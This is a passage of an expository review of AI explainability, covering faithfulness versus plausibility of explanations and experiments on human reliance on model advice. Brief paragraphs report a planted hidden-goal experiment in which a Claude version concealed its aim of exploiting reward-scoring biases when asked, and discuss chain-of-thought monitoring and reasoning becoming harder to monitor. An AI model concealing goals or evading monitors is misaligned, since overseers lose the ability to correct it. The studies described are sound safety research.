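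The problem of multiple circuit interpretations was worse in larger networks. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare units. These experiments used toy networks, and nobody can list every circuit in a large language model. Still, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

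Some researchers accept having many explanations of the same behaviour as long as each one predicts what the model will do or helps people control it. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to switch off an unwanted behaviour, but less satisfactory for a regulator who asks whether a lending model relies on applicants' postcodes. One circuit might reproduce the model's decisions using the postcode and another without it, and the regulator would need further interventions on the model to find out which one matters in practice.

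### Judging a model before release

A company deciding whether to release a model wants to know about problems that ordinary testing might miss. Anthropic describes an experiment in which it trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the automated systems that score a model's answers during training. The model was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked directly, but researchers found internal features related to those biases.

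Finding the goal was a useful success, since the model's own account would have misled them. But Anthropic had planted the goal, so there was certainly something to find. Before a real release, the company needs to know whether there is anything to find. Tools that give insight into a quarter of short prompts can provide evidence of a problem but are a weak basis for ruling one out.

Written reasoning has a more regular place in the documents that accompany a release. Davies and Bearman propose five things for companies to report:

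1. whether qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning and check relevant details of the model's architecture;
2. how readable the reasoning is;
3. how faithful it is;
4. how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor;
5. how much the reasoning helps the monitor.

At least one of the three companies has reported each item, but none has reported them all. Models' reasoning is also no longer guaranteed to be readable. When OpenAI described a recent case of misbehaving agents, it printed plain-language translations next to excerpts from their reasoning.

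OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, drew considerable criticism for it, and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure on a company may not be enough to preserve monitoring. Outsiders cannot reproduce most of the published scores because they lack the raw reasoning. In a pilot assessment in early 2026, however, companies shared internal models and their full chains of thought with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Davies and Bearman want their audit repeated by independent evaluators with similar access.

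## Why an unfaithful explanation can convince

Many people who receive an explanation of a model cannot test it. A doctor, for example, judges whether the explanation makes sense given the patient and her own knowledge. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that researchers often confuse faithfulness with *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people.

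Some systems are designed only to produce plausible explanations. Their engineers add a component that learns from human justifications how to write one for each prediction, so its explanations have the same weakness as a language model's rationale.

### One X-ray, four explanations

Rudin's X-ray network, which relied on the word "portable", can serve as an example. Suppose a hospital uses a network to detect pneumonia. A sound network responds to a cloudy patch in the lung. A faulty one responds to the word "portable", because staff use the portable machine mostly for patients who are too ill to leave their beds. A saliency map then highlights either the patch or the word:

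| | Map highlights the patch | Map highlights the word |
|---|---|---|
| Network uses the patch | Faithful and plausible: the doctor trusts a sound network | Unfaithful and implausible: the doctor distrusts a sound network |
| Network uses the word | Unfaithful and plausible: the doctor trusts a faulty network | Faithful and implausible: the doctor discovers the fault |

The doctor can see whether the map highlights the word (the column), but not whether the network uses it (the row). If the map highlights the word, she will suspect a problem and ask an engineer to investigate. She may be right, as the doctors were about asthma in the pneumonia model. Or it may be a false alarm, as when some methods highlighted the hospital tag for networks that did not use it. A false alarm wastes time and may lead the hospital to discard a good model, but the engineer can show that the network doesn't use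 the word by covering it and running the network again.

If the map highlights the patch, she has no reason to call anyone. A faulty network with a plausible map stays in use, and the map gives her another reason to trust it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this combination may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who believes that an explanation shows how a model predicted rearrest.

A short calculation shows how little a plausible map may be worth. Suppose that one network in five is faulty, and that a fairly faithful method highlights the patch for 90% of sound networks and 10% of faulty ones. After seeing the patch highlighted, the doctor can put the chance of a fault at

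(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.03

This is a large improvement on 0.2. But if the method highlights the patch for 90% of networks of both kinds, perhaps because it responds to the outlines in the image, the chance stays at 0.2. The two methods can produce the same picture, so she would need to know how the method performs on faulty networks before the picture could reassure her at all.

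### Feeling that one understands

People overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. In experiments that Rozenblit and Keil published in 2002, participants rated their understanding of how 48 items work, such as a zip or a can opener, on a 7-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts, their ratings fell after they had to explain the mechanisms. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

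Later studies found this *illusion of explanatory depth* in children and in both novice and expert adults. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so trying to explain something may make people more cautious about their knowledge in general.

One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a wireless speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want instructions, and an account of short-range radio waves would not help.

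A loan officer could make the same mistake with a feature attribution. If the applicant's balance has a score of −16, the officer can tell her that her low balance counted against her, and may feel they now know how the model treats balances. But, as the two loan models with equal scores showed, the officer can't tell from the −16 whether another $500 would help her. Trust in the source could make this worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they understand more when they believe an authority has given them a deep explanation, even if it was shallow. The original experiments used household objects and similar things, so applying their results to models is an inference, though a reasonable one.

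### Irrelevant neuroscience

People also like explanations for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, they prefer explanations that are longer, include more causes, or add an empty label for the thing being explained. A bank that blames a refusal on the applicant's "risk profile" may be offering such a label.

In the best-known experiments on this weakness, published in 2008, Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, such as that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. Each description came with either a good explanation (people have trouble taking someone else's point of view) or a bad one that restated the finding (people make more mistakes when judging what others know). Some versions also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which added nothing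 to the argument. The irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings that 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students gave to bad explanations, but it did not raise the ratings given by 48 experts.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study online with 430 people. Adding neuroscience to an explanation again raised its ratings mainly among people with less expertise. Unlike in the original, it did not help bad explanations more than good ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a small difference given that the bad ones explained nothing. Ratings varied about as much between psychological findings as between good and bad explanations. In the classroom version, which used a single finding, 887 students gave the good explanation a higher average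 rating without neuroscience (0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2) than with it (0.28).

The effect is therefore real but modest, and it depends on the material. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 people, by Bennett and McLaughlin, also found a mild effect. It was stronger on readers' satisfaction than on jury verdicts or judgements of how convincing an explanation was.

The related claim that pictures of brains make a text more credible has not held up. Michael, Newman and colleagues ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013). When they combined their data with the original study's, the estimated effect was tiny and could have been zero. It would therefore be rash to assume that a saliency map persuades people just because it is a picture.

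Readers in these experiments had an advantage over people who receive explanations of models, because a careful reader can notice that a bad explanation is circular. On average, participants did prefer the good explanations. An unfaithful explanation of a model can be logical and medically sensible but still misdescribe the model, and the reader cannot see the mismatch.

### The husky and the flute

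An image classifier scores every class it knows, so one can make a saliency map for each class from the same photograph. Rudin's maps of a dog photograph for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost alike. A reader who sees only the husky map will probably conclude that the network recognised the dog by the highlighted parts, but nobody would accept the same highlights as an explanation for labelling the picture a flute.

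The husky map seems convincing because readers know how the highlighted parts would help a person recognise a dog, and they assume that the network uses them in the same way. But the map shows only where the network is sensitive to changes. Rudin adds that such maps tend to highlight edges, so they could be identical for every class even if the network is always wrong.

Both maps may be faithful. If a map shows only the size of each pixel's effect, a pixel that raises the husky score and lowers the flute score can look equally bright in both. But such a map doesn't show why the network chose "husky" over the alternatives, which is what the reader wanted to know.

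Researchers often demonstrate a method by showing only the saliency map for the correct class. Rudin calls this misleading because it can create false confidence in both the method and the network. Showing the map for the runner-up class beside it would take almost no extra work. If the two maps look alike, the reader will know that they don't explain why the network chose one class over the other.

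### Shuffled explanations for doctors

Jacovi and Goldberg cite a finding by Kaur and colleagues that even machine learning experts tend to trust the faithfulness of explanations too much. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested medical experts by giving them deliberately wrong explanations.

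Their system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists the ten most important reasons for each dose. Four junior and four more experienced clinicians chose doses without help, then with the recommended dose, and then with the dose and its explanation. Their average confidence rose from 7.79 with the dose alone to 8.49 out of 10 when they also saw the explanation, but the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant.

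For ten cases, He and colleagues replaced the real explanations with false ones by giving each feature another feature's contribution. For example, blood glucose's contribution might appear beside body weight. Experts checked that none of the results matched a plausible clinical situation, even a rare one. The clinicians did not know that the explanations were false.

The explanations helped less, and in some cases the false ones did harm. Junior doctors were especially vulnerable. Clinicians therefore pay attention to the content of explanations, since the contents of the list affected them even though the dose came from the same model.

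It is less clear whether the false explanations convinced anyone. He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so a doctor who noticed that the list was nonsense and became less sure of a correct dose would also lower the score. The experiment was small, and by design it belongs in the top right cell of the X-ray table, where the explanation is implausible but the model may be sound. Plausible false explanations would presumably be harder for junior doctors to detect, but only an experiment that used them could show this.

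### Explanations in court

People on the receiving end of a decision also respond to explanations. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. Participants answered on seven-point scales:

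| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Explanations increased trust considerably, though people who received one still leaned slightly towards an appeal. The researchers attribute most of the effect to respect, as people felt that a court that explained itself took them seriously. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia had already found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people consider AI judges less fair than human ones, and that making an AI judge's decisions more interpretable narrows the gap.

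Showing respect is a good reason for a court to explain its decisions, but an inaccurate explanation can show respect too. The participants were imagining the case and had no system to check the explanation against, so their trust cannot have depended on whether it was faithful. If real litigants react the same way, faithful explanations could keep some of them from filing hopeless appeals, but plausible false ones could also deter people who would have won.

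### Rewarding agreement

Developers can make this problem worse by selecting explanations that experts like. He and colleagues did so for a sensible reason. Standard methods sometimes gave reasons that contradicted medical knowledge, and they feared that these would confuse clinicians. They therefore fitted each explanation by minimising

error in reproducing the model's outputs + Σ λₖ × violation of medical constraint k

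The first term rewards faithfulness to the model. The second penalises explanations that conflict with what doctors know, and each λₖ sets the weight of one constraint. The constraints changed only the explanation, not the model that recommended the doses.

The day before, staff had cut one patient's insulin before lunch from 6 units to 3, and his blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. This combination is a reason to give more insulin, but according to the original explanation, it had lowered the recommended dose. According to the explanation produced with the constraint, it had raised the dose.

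If the explanation method had misread the model, the constraint corrected a mistake. But if the model really had lowered the dose for this reason, the original explanation had exposed a dangerous fault, and the constraint hid it. Comparing the explanation with medical knowledge cannot show which of these happened. To find out, someone would have to change the two measurements and run the model again.

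The evaluation also favoured explanations that agreed with specialists. Three specialists picked the most influential features for each dose, and He and colleagues counted how many of these appeared among the explanation's top ten. The share rose from 58.6% to 80.6% after the constraints were added. The specialists' choices reflect what ought to determine an insulin dose, so they are a poor guide to what determines the model's. He and colleagues also criticised SHAP because its scores showed no significant link between age and dose, but the model may make little use of age. They did examine the model directly with *permutation importance*, which scrambles a feature's values and measures how much the predictions worsen. This confirmed that earlier insulin doses matter, but the method cannot show whether the reason given for a particular patient's dose is true.

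There is a case for such constraints, because the explanation contains a number for every feature and every pair of features, and many sets of numbers may reproduce the model's outputs about equally well. Choosing the most sensible of these sets doesn't make the explanation less faithful. Developers could show this by reporting the first term of the formula with and without the constraints. If the term barely changes, the explanation has become clearer to doctors and remained about as faithful to the model, but if it rises sharply, the explanation has become more agreeable to them and less faithful.

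The pneumonia model's developers could have forced its explanation to state that asthma raises the risk of death. Doctors would have approved of that explanation, but the model would still have rated asthmatic patients as low-risk. Doctors were able to correct the model because they could read its actual term for asthma.

*Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski, 2026) points out that when several methods give different explanations, users may accept the one that confirms what they expected. It also notes that a developer can deliberately modify a model so that its explanations look harmless while it keeps making biased decisions.

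### Does an explanation have to be plausible?

One objection is that faithfulness alone is worthless. A printout of every weight in a neural network is perfectly faithful, but no doctor could use it. On this view, an explanation must be plausible as well as faithful.

People do need to understand an explanation, but Jacovi and Goldberg treat readability as separate from plausibility. A doctor immediately understands that a network relied on the word "portable", and the explanation is valuable because this strikes her as a bad reason for a diagnosis. If explanations had to be plausible, developers would have to discard the ones that reveal the most serious faults.

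Still, an explanation has to convince someone before it can change a decision. A doctor who dismisses every surprising explanation as a software error will never discover a fault. She needs evidence that the method is faithful, so that she has reason to believe a surprising explanation.

That evidence will rarely be perfect, and Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They would prefer researchers to establish whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. A method might work well for film reviews but not for answering questions.

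### Telling the two apart

People's ratings of an explanation do not measure its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. The exception is a model with a planted rule, because its builders know in advance what a faithful explanation should describe.

An explanation that helps users make better decisions is not necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve. Yet every explanation would be false, because the highlights had nothing to do with how the model made its predictions.

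The prediction test that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed is more informative. Doctors could see the explanation for one X-ray and then predict the network's output for a healthy lung with the word "portable" in the corner. A faithful explanation of the faulty network would lead them to expect a false diagnosis of pneumonia, while a merely plausible one would not. The test has to include cases in which the network is wrong, because doctors can often predict its correct answers from their own medical knowledge. Jacovi and Goldberg would apply the same standards to models whose makers call them inherently interpretable. Many researchers treated *attention weights*, the numbers a language model uses to weight the words in its input, as a direct view of the model's reasoning until studies cast doubt on this.

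Researchers could turn the X-ray table into an experiment to measure how strongly plausibility alone persuades people. They would train one network to use the patch and another to use the word, then show doctors both maps for each network. Doctors who see only the maps should trust the two networks equally whenever the maps match, because they have no other information. Researchers could then let half the doctors cover parts of the image and rerun the network, and test whether those doctors stop trusting the faulty one.

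## Whether explanations improve human decisions

A bank that shows explanations to its loan officers hopes the officers will follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers can test whether explanations have this effect by giving people a model's advice on cases with known answers, showing explanations to only some of them, and comparing the two groups' decisions.

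### Measuring reliance

*Reliance* is acting on a model's advice, whereas *trust* is an attitude towards the model. A loan officer may distrust a model and still follow it because she is short of time. *Overreliance* means accepting an output that is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting one that is right. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

If a task has only two possible answers, the accuracy of a person working with a model depends on three numbers:

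team accuracy = p × (acceptance when the model is right) + (1 − p) × (override when it is wrong)

Here p is the share of cases the model gets right. The formula needs exactly two options, because with more, rejecting a wrong answer doesn't guarantee choosing the right one. If there are ten possible diagnoses, a doctor who rejects a wrong one may choose another wrong one.

Suppose that an explanation makes people accept the model's output more often, by d percentage points, whether the output is right or wrong. Team accuracy then changes by

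p × d − (1 − p) × d = (2p − 1) × d

If an explanation makes people accept a model's advice on yes-or-no questions 10 percentage points more often, whether the advice is right or wrong, they have not become better at spotting errors. Their accuracy still rises by five points if the model is right 75% of the time, and falls by two points if it is right 40% of the time. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation helped people judge the advice. Researchers need to report acceptance separately for right and wrong advice.

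### Used cars

For *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or assessed used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking price in each of 16 listings was reasonable or too high, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts supplied the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right in exactly 75% of cases. Half the participants also read the model's explanations.

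| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the advice when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode the advice when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The task has two options, so the formula applies:

without explanations: 0.75 × 69.9% + 0.25 × 40.0% = 62.4%

with explanations: 0.75 × 74.6% + 0.25 × 37.7% = 65.4%

If the model had been right 80% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the results would have been 63.9% and 67.2%. Someone who followed all the advice would have scored 75% in the actual experiment and 80% in the imagined one.

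The improvement was significant on the preregistered one-sided test but would be borderline on a two-sided test. It came from people agreeing with the advice more often. They accepted right advice 4.7 points more often and wrong advice 2.3 points more often, though the second increase could be due to chance. If the explanations had helped people spot errors, acceptance of wrong advice should have fallen. The effect on acceptance did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, although an experiment of this size could miss a small difference.

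Across all conditions, participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of their decisions, and about two thirds of these overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. To do better than the model alone, a person has to gain more from catching its errors than she loses by rejecting its right answers. If the model is right 75% of the time, someone who catches 40% of its errors gains 0.25 × 40 = 10 percentage points. Rejecting 13.3% of its right answers would cancel that gain, because 0.75 × 13.3 is also 10. The participants rejected more than a quarter of the right answers.

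Some participants also saw two partial verdicts from GPT-5.1, one based only on the photographs and one only on the technical details. When the partial verdicts agreed, showing them made people accept more of the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Acceptance of right advice rose from 70.8% to 80.0%, and the share of wrong advice that people overrode fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. Yet the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed. When they conflicted, showing them made almost no difference.

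Earlier experiments had similar results. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found, according to Mishra and colleagues' summary, that explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong. Mishra and colleagues also cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. This is a demanding comparison, because a team can do worse than the AI and still do much better than the person alone, which matters wherever a person has to make the final decision. But another meta-analysis they cite compared advice with and without explanations and found that explanations added nothing to the benefit of the predictions.

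### Neurosurgeons and highlighted scans

The participants in the used-car experiment saw the advice from the start, so nobody can tell whether someone who accepted it was persuaded or had already reached the same answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 dealt with this problem by asking for a judgement before showing the advice. Researchers can then calculate two rates:

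relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first judgements followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first judgements kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first judgements followed by wrong advice

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of them residents, to decide from brain scans whether a tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or a lower-grade glioma. For each of 25 scans, the surgeons first gave their own judgement. They could revise it after seeing an AI model's prediction, and again after seeing a coloured map of the regions that had influenced the model. The researchers had compared 16 methods of making such maps and chosen SmoothGrad because it scored best on faithfulness to the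 model.

Average accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the map. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant. The model alone was 88.0% accurate.

The surgeons made 759 decisions with the model's help, and they were much better at rejecting its wrong predictions than at accepting its correct ones. In 94 decisions, their first judgement was wrong and the model was right. They corrected 36 of these after seeing the prediction, a relative AI reliance of 38%. In another 50, their first judgement was right and the model was wrong. They kept their answer in 42 of these, a relative self-reliance of 84%.

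The maps, which were chosen for their faithfulness, then led the surgeons to change 13 decisions, nine for the better and four for the worse. Of all the surgeons' decisions, 89 involved a wrong prediction from the model. The surgeons made the same mistake as the model in 47 of these after seeing its prediction and in 46 after seeing the map.

Jin and colleagues think the maps failed because they showed where the model had responded, but not which clinical feature it had detected there or why that feature mattered. The study's design may also have disadvantaged the maps, since the surgeons had already committed themselves twice before seeing one. The surgeons wanted explanations mainly when they disagreed with the model, and two thirds of them asked for one in fewer than 30% of cases.

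### Apartments with too many bathrooms

If the problem lies with post-hoc explanations, people should make better decisions with a model they can read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear formula. Some could see the formula, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, but everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the model's presentation.

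The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's outputs on ten ordinary apartments, so this version was the most interpretable by the test that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. But these people followed the model no more closely than those who saw an eight-feature black box, although everyone would have made more accurate estimates on average by copying the model's prediction.

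The last two apartments tested whether participants would correct the formula's mistakes. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula greatly overpriced because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the formula corrected this price less than those who could not. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Participants with a model estimated its price less accurately than those without one, and those who could see the formula did worse than those with a black-box model.

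A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten to match ordinary American homes, produced nearly the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they heard about the model. Those who then saw a formula corrected its mistakes better than participants who saw one in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

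Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula probably overloaded people with information, so that they failed to notice the strange apartment. The later experiments support this, because an early estimate and a warning both draw attention to the case itself. The participants were lay people who received a flat payment. The three-bathroom apartment also had no true price, so the claim that the model overpriced it is based on common sense and on the lower estimates made by people without a model.

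These results seem to conflict with the pneumonia study, in which doctors discovered the misleading asthma term by reading the model, but those doctors were examining the model as a whole and did not have to decide about a patient at the same time. An analyst who spent an afternoon on the apartment formula would probably check what price it gives for a one-bedroom home with three bathrooms. A readable model may be more useful for checking it before release than for making decisions case by case, and the apartment experiments tested only case-by-case use.

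### Dermatologists who did better

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) obtained a more encouraging result. Each of 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of skin lesions as melanomas or harmless moles. In the first phase, they saw only the model's diagnosis. In the second, they also saw written descriptions of the recognised signs of melanoma the model had detected, and their locations on the lesion. The model was trained to give these explanations using images that dermatologists had annotated.

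*Balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that a doctor identifies correctly, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The gain was statistically significant but small, equivalent to roughly one more image identified correctly for every two doctors. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

The second phase used the same images as the first, so part of the improvement could come from seeing them twice. A comparison group that saw diagnoses without explanations both times would separate the two effects. The average also doesn't show whether the doctors got better at catching the model's mistakes or just agreed with it more often. The study is still evidence that a good explanation may help specialists a little. The difference between its explanations and the surgeons' maps could matter, because a dermatologist can look at the lesion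 and check whether the named sign is there.

Other positive results depend more obviously on which cases were chosen. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explained advice, but its participants saw only correct advice. This makes p = 1, so the second term of the formula disappears and anything that increases agreement also increases accuracy. The researchers acknowledge this limit and recommend testing different kinds of error.

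### Adding up the medical studies

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of models that read medical images. For each outcome, the table shows the results of the studies that measured it explicitly. "Safety" means that explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions uncritically.

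| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The review's count of 23 positive results out of 34 for diagnostic decisions overstates how often explanations helped. One example it gives of a positive effect is the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, but most of that rise came before they saw any explanation. A study that compares explained advice with no advice at all cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice.

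Most of the studies were also small, with about two thirds involving ten clinicians or fewer. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias. The neurosurgeon study is one of these eight. In another, 45 emergency physicians used a model with heatmaps while treating real patients, and it did not change their diagnoses. In a third, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases less accurately as the explanations became more detailed.

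Safety is the most important outcome for high-stakes decisions, but hardly any studies measured it. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians went along with the model 86% of the time, even on cases that the researchers had deliberately misclassified. Such deference is most dangerous when a model's errors follow a pattern. *An Exploratory Study*, a test of language models on urological images, cites a 2023 JAMA experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians became significantly less accurate when they used AI deliberately biased against groups including elderly and obese patients. Anything that increases agreement with such a model will do the most harm to the patients it already misclassifies.

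*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a wider review of AI in healthcare, also found mixed results. It identified 53 studies that dealt with explanations or ways of communicating uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported benefits, such as better accuracy or easier interpretation, and 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or encouraged overreliance. The counts overlap because some studies found both.

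### The cost of checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) offers a possible explanation for these results. As Mishra and colleagues report, it suggests that transparency is most useful when people can use it to confirm or reject an answer. Suppose a loan officer is told that the model put the applicant's income at $50,000, and which line of the payslip to check. If the payslip shows $80,000, she can catch the error in seconds. A score of −5 for income gives her nothing to check, even if it is perfectly faithful to the model.

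This account fits the main experiments fairly well. The used-car explanations included reasons for the model's verdict but no new facts about the car. The surgeons' maps highlighted regions of the scan but no specific signs to look for, while the dermatologists' explanations listed visible signs. But the account is easy to apply once the results are known. A stricter test would be to give people the same information in forms that take more or less work to check. One small study in Ud Din's review also counts against this account. Six clinicians saw explanations based on medical concepts and typical examples, which should be relatively easy to check, and became more confident in the model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

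Even a possible check may not be worth the trouble. In simplified form,

value of a check = chance that the model is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × loss avoided

Suppose a loan model is wrong about one application in five, a check reveals half of its errors, and each error caught saves the bank $200. A check is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × $200 = $20. If the loan officer's time for a check costs $10, she should do it. With a better model that is wrong about one application in twenty, the check is worth only $5, so she should skip it. Some overreliance on a good model is therefore reasonable, at least from the bank's point of view, though the applicant would value the loss from an error differently.

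Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice. As Raees and Papangelis describe the argument, people weigh the benefit of a correct answer against the effort of finding it, so they take more care over an email to their boss than over guessing the mood of a tweet. An explanation can then reduce overreliance by making the AI's answer easier to check, but it will do little if reading it is as hard as solving the problem. This could explain why the same kind of explanation helps in one experiment and not in another. It also suggests that experiments with paid volunteers, who lose nothing by being wrong, may exaggerate overreliance among professionals.

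Expertise affects how much effort it takes to check a model's advice and how likely the check is to succeed. In the used-car experiment, people who knew more about cars overrode wrong advice more often. Among the neurosurgeons, the model's predictions helped residents and fellows more than senior surgeons. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports a similar pattern from a study of brain scans by Schramm and colleagues, in which a language model helped readers less the more experienced they were. Less experienced people thus gain most from good advice but have less knowledge with which to recognise bad advice. Junior doctors, for example, were especially vulnerable in the insulin experiment with shuffled explanations. Most research on appropriate reliance cannot settle how experts behave, because 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

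Time pressure should have the same effect, since it leaves people less time for each check. It may explain why the emergency physicians ignored their heatmaps, though they may also have had good reasons to trust their own diagnoses. None of these experiments varied the time available while keeping everything else the same, so its effect on the use of explanations is still largely unknown.

### Evidence, uncertainty and a first judgement

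If the aim is to help people check a model's output, a system could show them evidence about the case instead of an explanation of the model. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight factual claims. For each claim, participants saw a language model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could open in the same window. Two thirds also received a written explanation. All participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

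In the fact-checking experiment, participants accepted the verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong, a gap of about 38 points. In the used-car experiment, the corresponding gap was only 10 points without explanations and 12 with them. The tasks are too different to compare strictly, and everyone in the fact-checking experiment had the documents, so its results don't measure how much the documents helped. But the explanations in that experiment did not significantly change how often participants accepted either right or wrong verdicts, and participants cited the documents as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else.

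The explanations made readers less likely to open all the documents. Of the readers without an explanation, 83% opened them all, compared with 55–57% of those with one.

Many people evidently treated the explanation as a substitute for reading, which saves time if the explanation is accurate but hides the problem if it is not. Convenience also mattered, since 64% of these participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas people in earlier research that Warren and colleagues cite clicked on links to outside sources only 22–28% of the time. Evidence can also mislead. The documents did not name their sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

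A system can also show how likely its output is to be right. This is closer to what a loan officer needs to know than a list of features, if the figure is *calibrated*, meaning that outputs with a stated certainty of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Participants in the fact-checking experiment used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. But the researchers had chosen claims for which certainty was unrelated to correctness, so people gained nothing by following it. Mishra and colleagues cite experiments in which information about the likelihood of an error helped people tell right advice from wrong, but Raees and Papangelis list showing the AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance. Even a calibrated figure does not reveal a fault that is also in the test data. The pneumonia model could have rated an asthmatic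 patient as low-risk with high certainty, and been correct according to its hospital records.

Some explanation designs make people compare alternatives. Ud Din and colleagues describe one that presented arguments for and against a diagnosis, which improved accuracy and the calibration of trust among ten clinicians. Another showed similar past cases to 16 clinicians, whose accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both designs are promising because they give clinicians arguments or cases to weigh, but the samples are too small to support a general recommendation.

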